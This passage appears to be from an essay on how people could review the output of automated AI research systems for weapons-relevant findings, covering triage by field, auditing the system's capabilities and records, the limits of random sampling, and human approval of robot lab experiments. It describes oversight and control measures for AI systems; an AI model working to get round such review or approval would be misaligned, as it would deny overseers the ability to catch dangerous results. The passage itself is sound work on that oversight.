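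Mathematics papers should take little effort to triage because most have no plausible connection to a weapon. The main exception is a result that could break widely used encryption. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts come with formal proofs that a computer can check, but this only establishes that a result is correct. Virology papers produced at the same rate would need far more expert attention, and it might not be possible to check their conclusions automatically.

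The reviewing workload could grow quickly. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) surveys systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions, and suggests that thousands could work together on one problem. He argues that their development must include rigorous evaluation and complete records of how each result was produced.

Reviewers could therefore examine the system that writes the papers as well as the papers. They would test its dangerous capabilities, decide which subjects it may work on and approve sensitive research questions before it starts. One review could cover thousands of papers, and it would come early enough to meet Imperiale's objection. The system's records would also show which questions it had pursued without publishing the answers.

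A system that passes its tests may still discover something dangerous by accident. Checking a random sample of its papers would help only a little. If reviewers examined 300 and found nothing dangerous, as many as 1% of its papers could still be dangerous, or 100 in a batch of 10,000. Reviewers would still have to screen every paper in sensitive fields, but they could pass papers in subjects such as pure mathematics after a quick check.

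Some AI systems also control laboratory robots. A review before publication would come too late to stop such a system from making a dangerous organism, so people would have to approve its experiments before the robots ran them.
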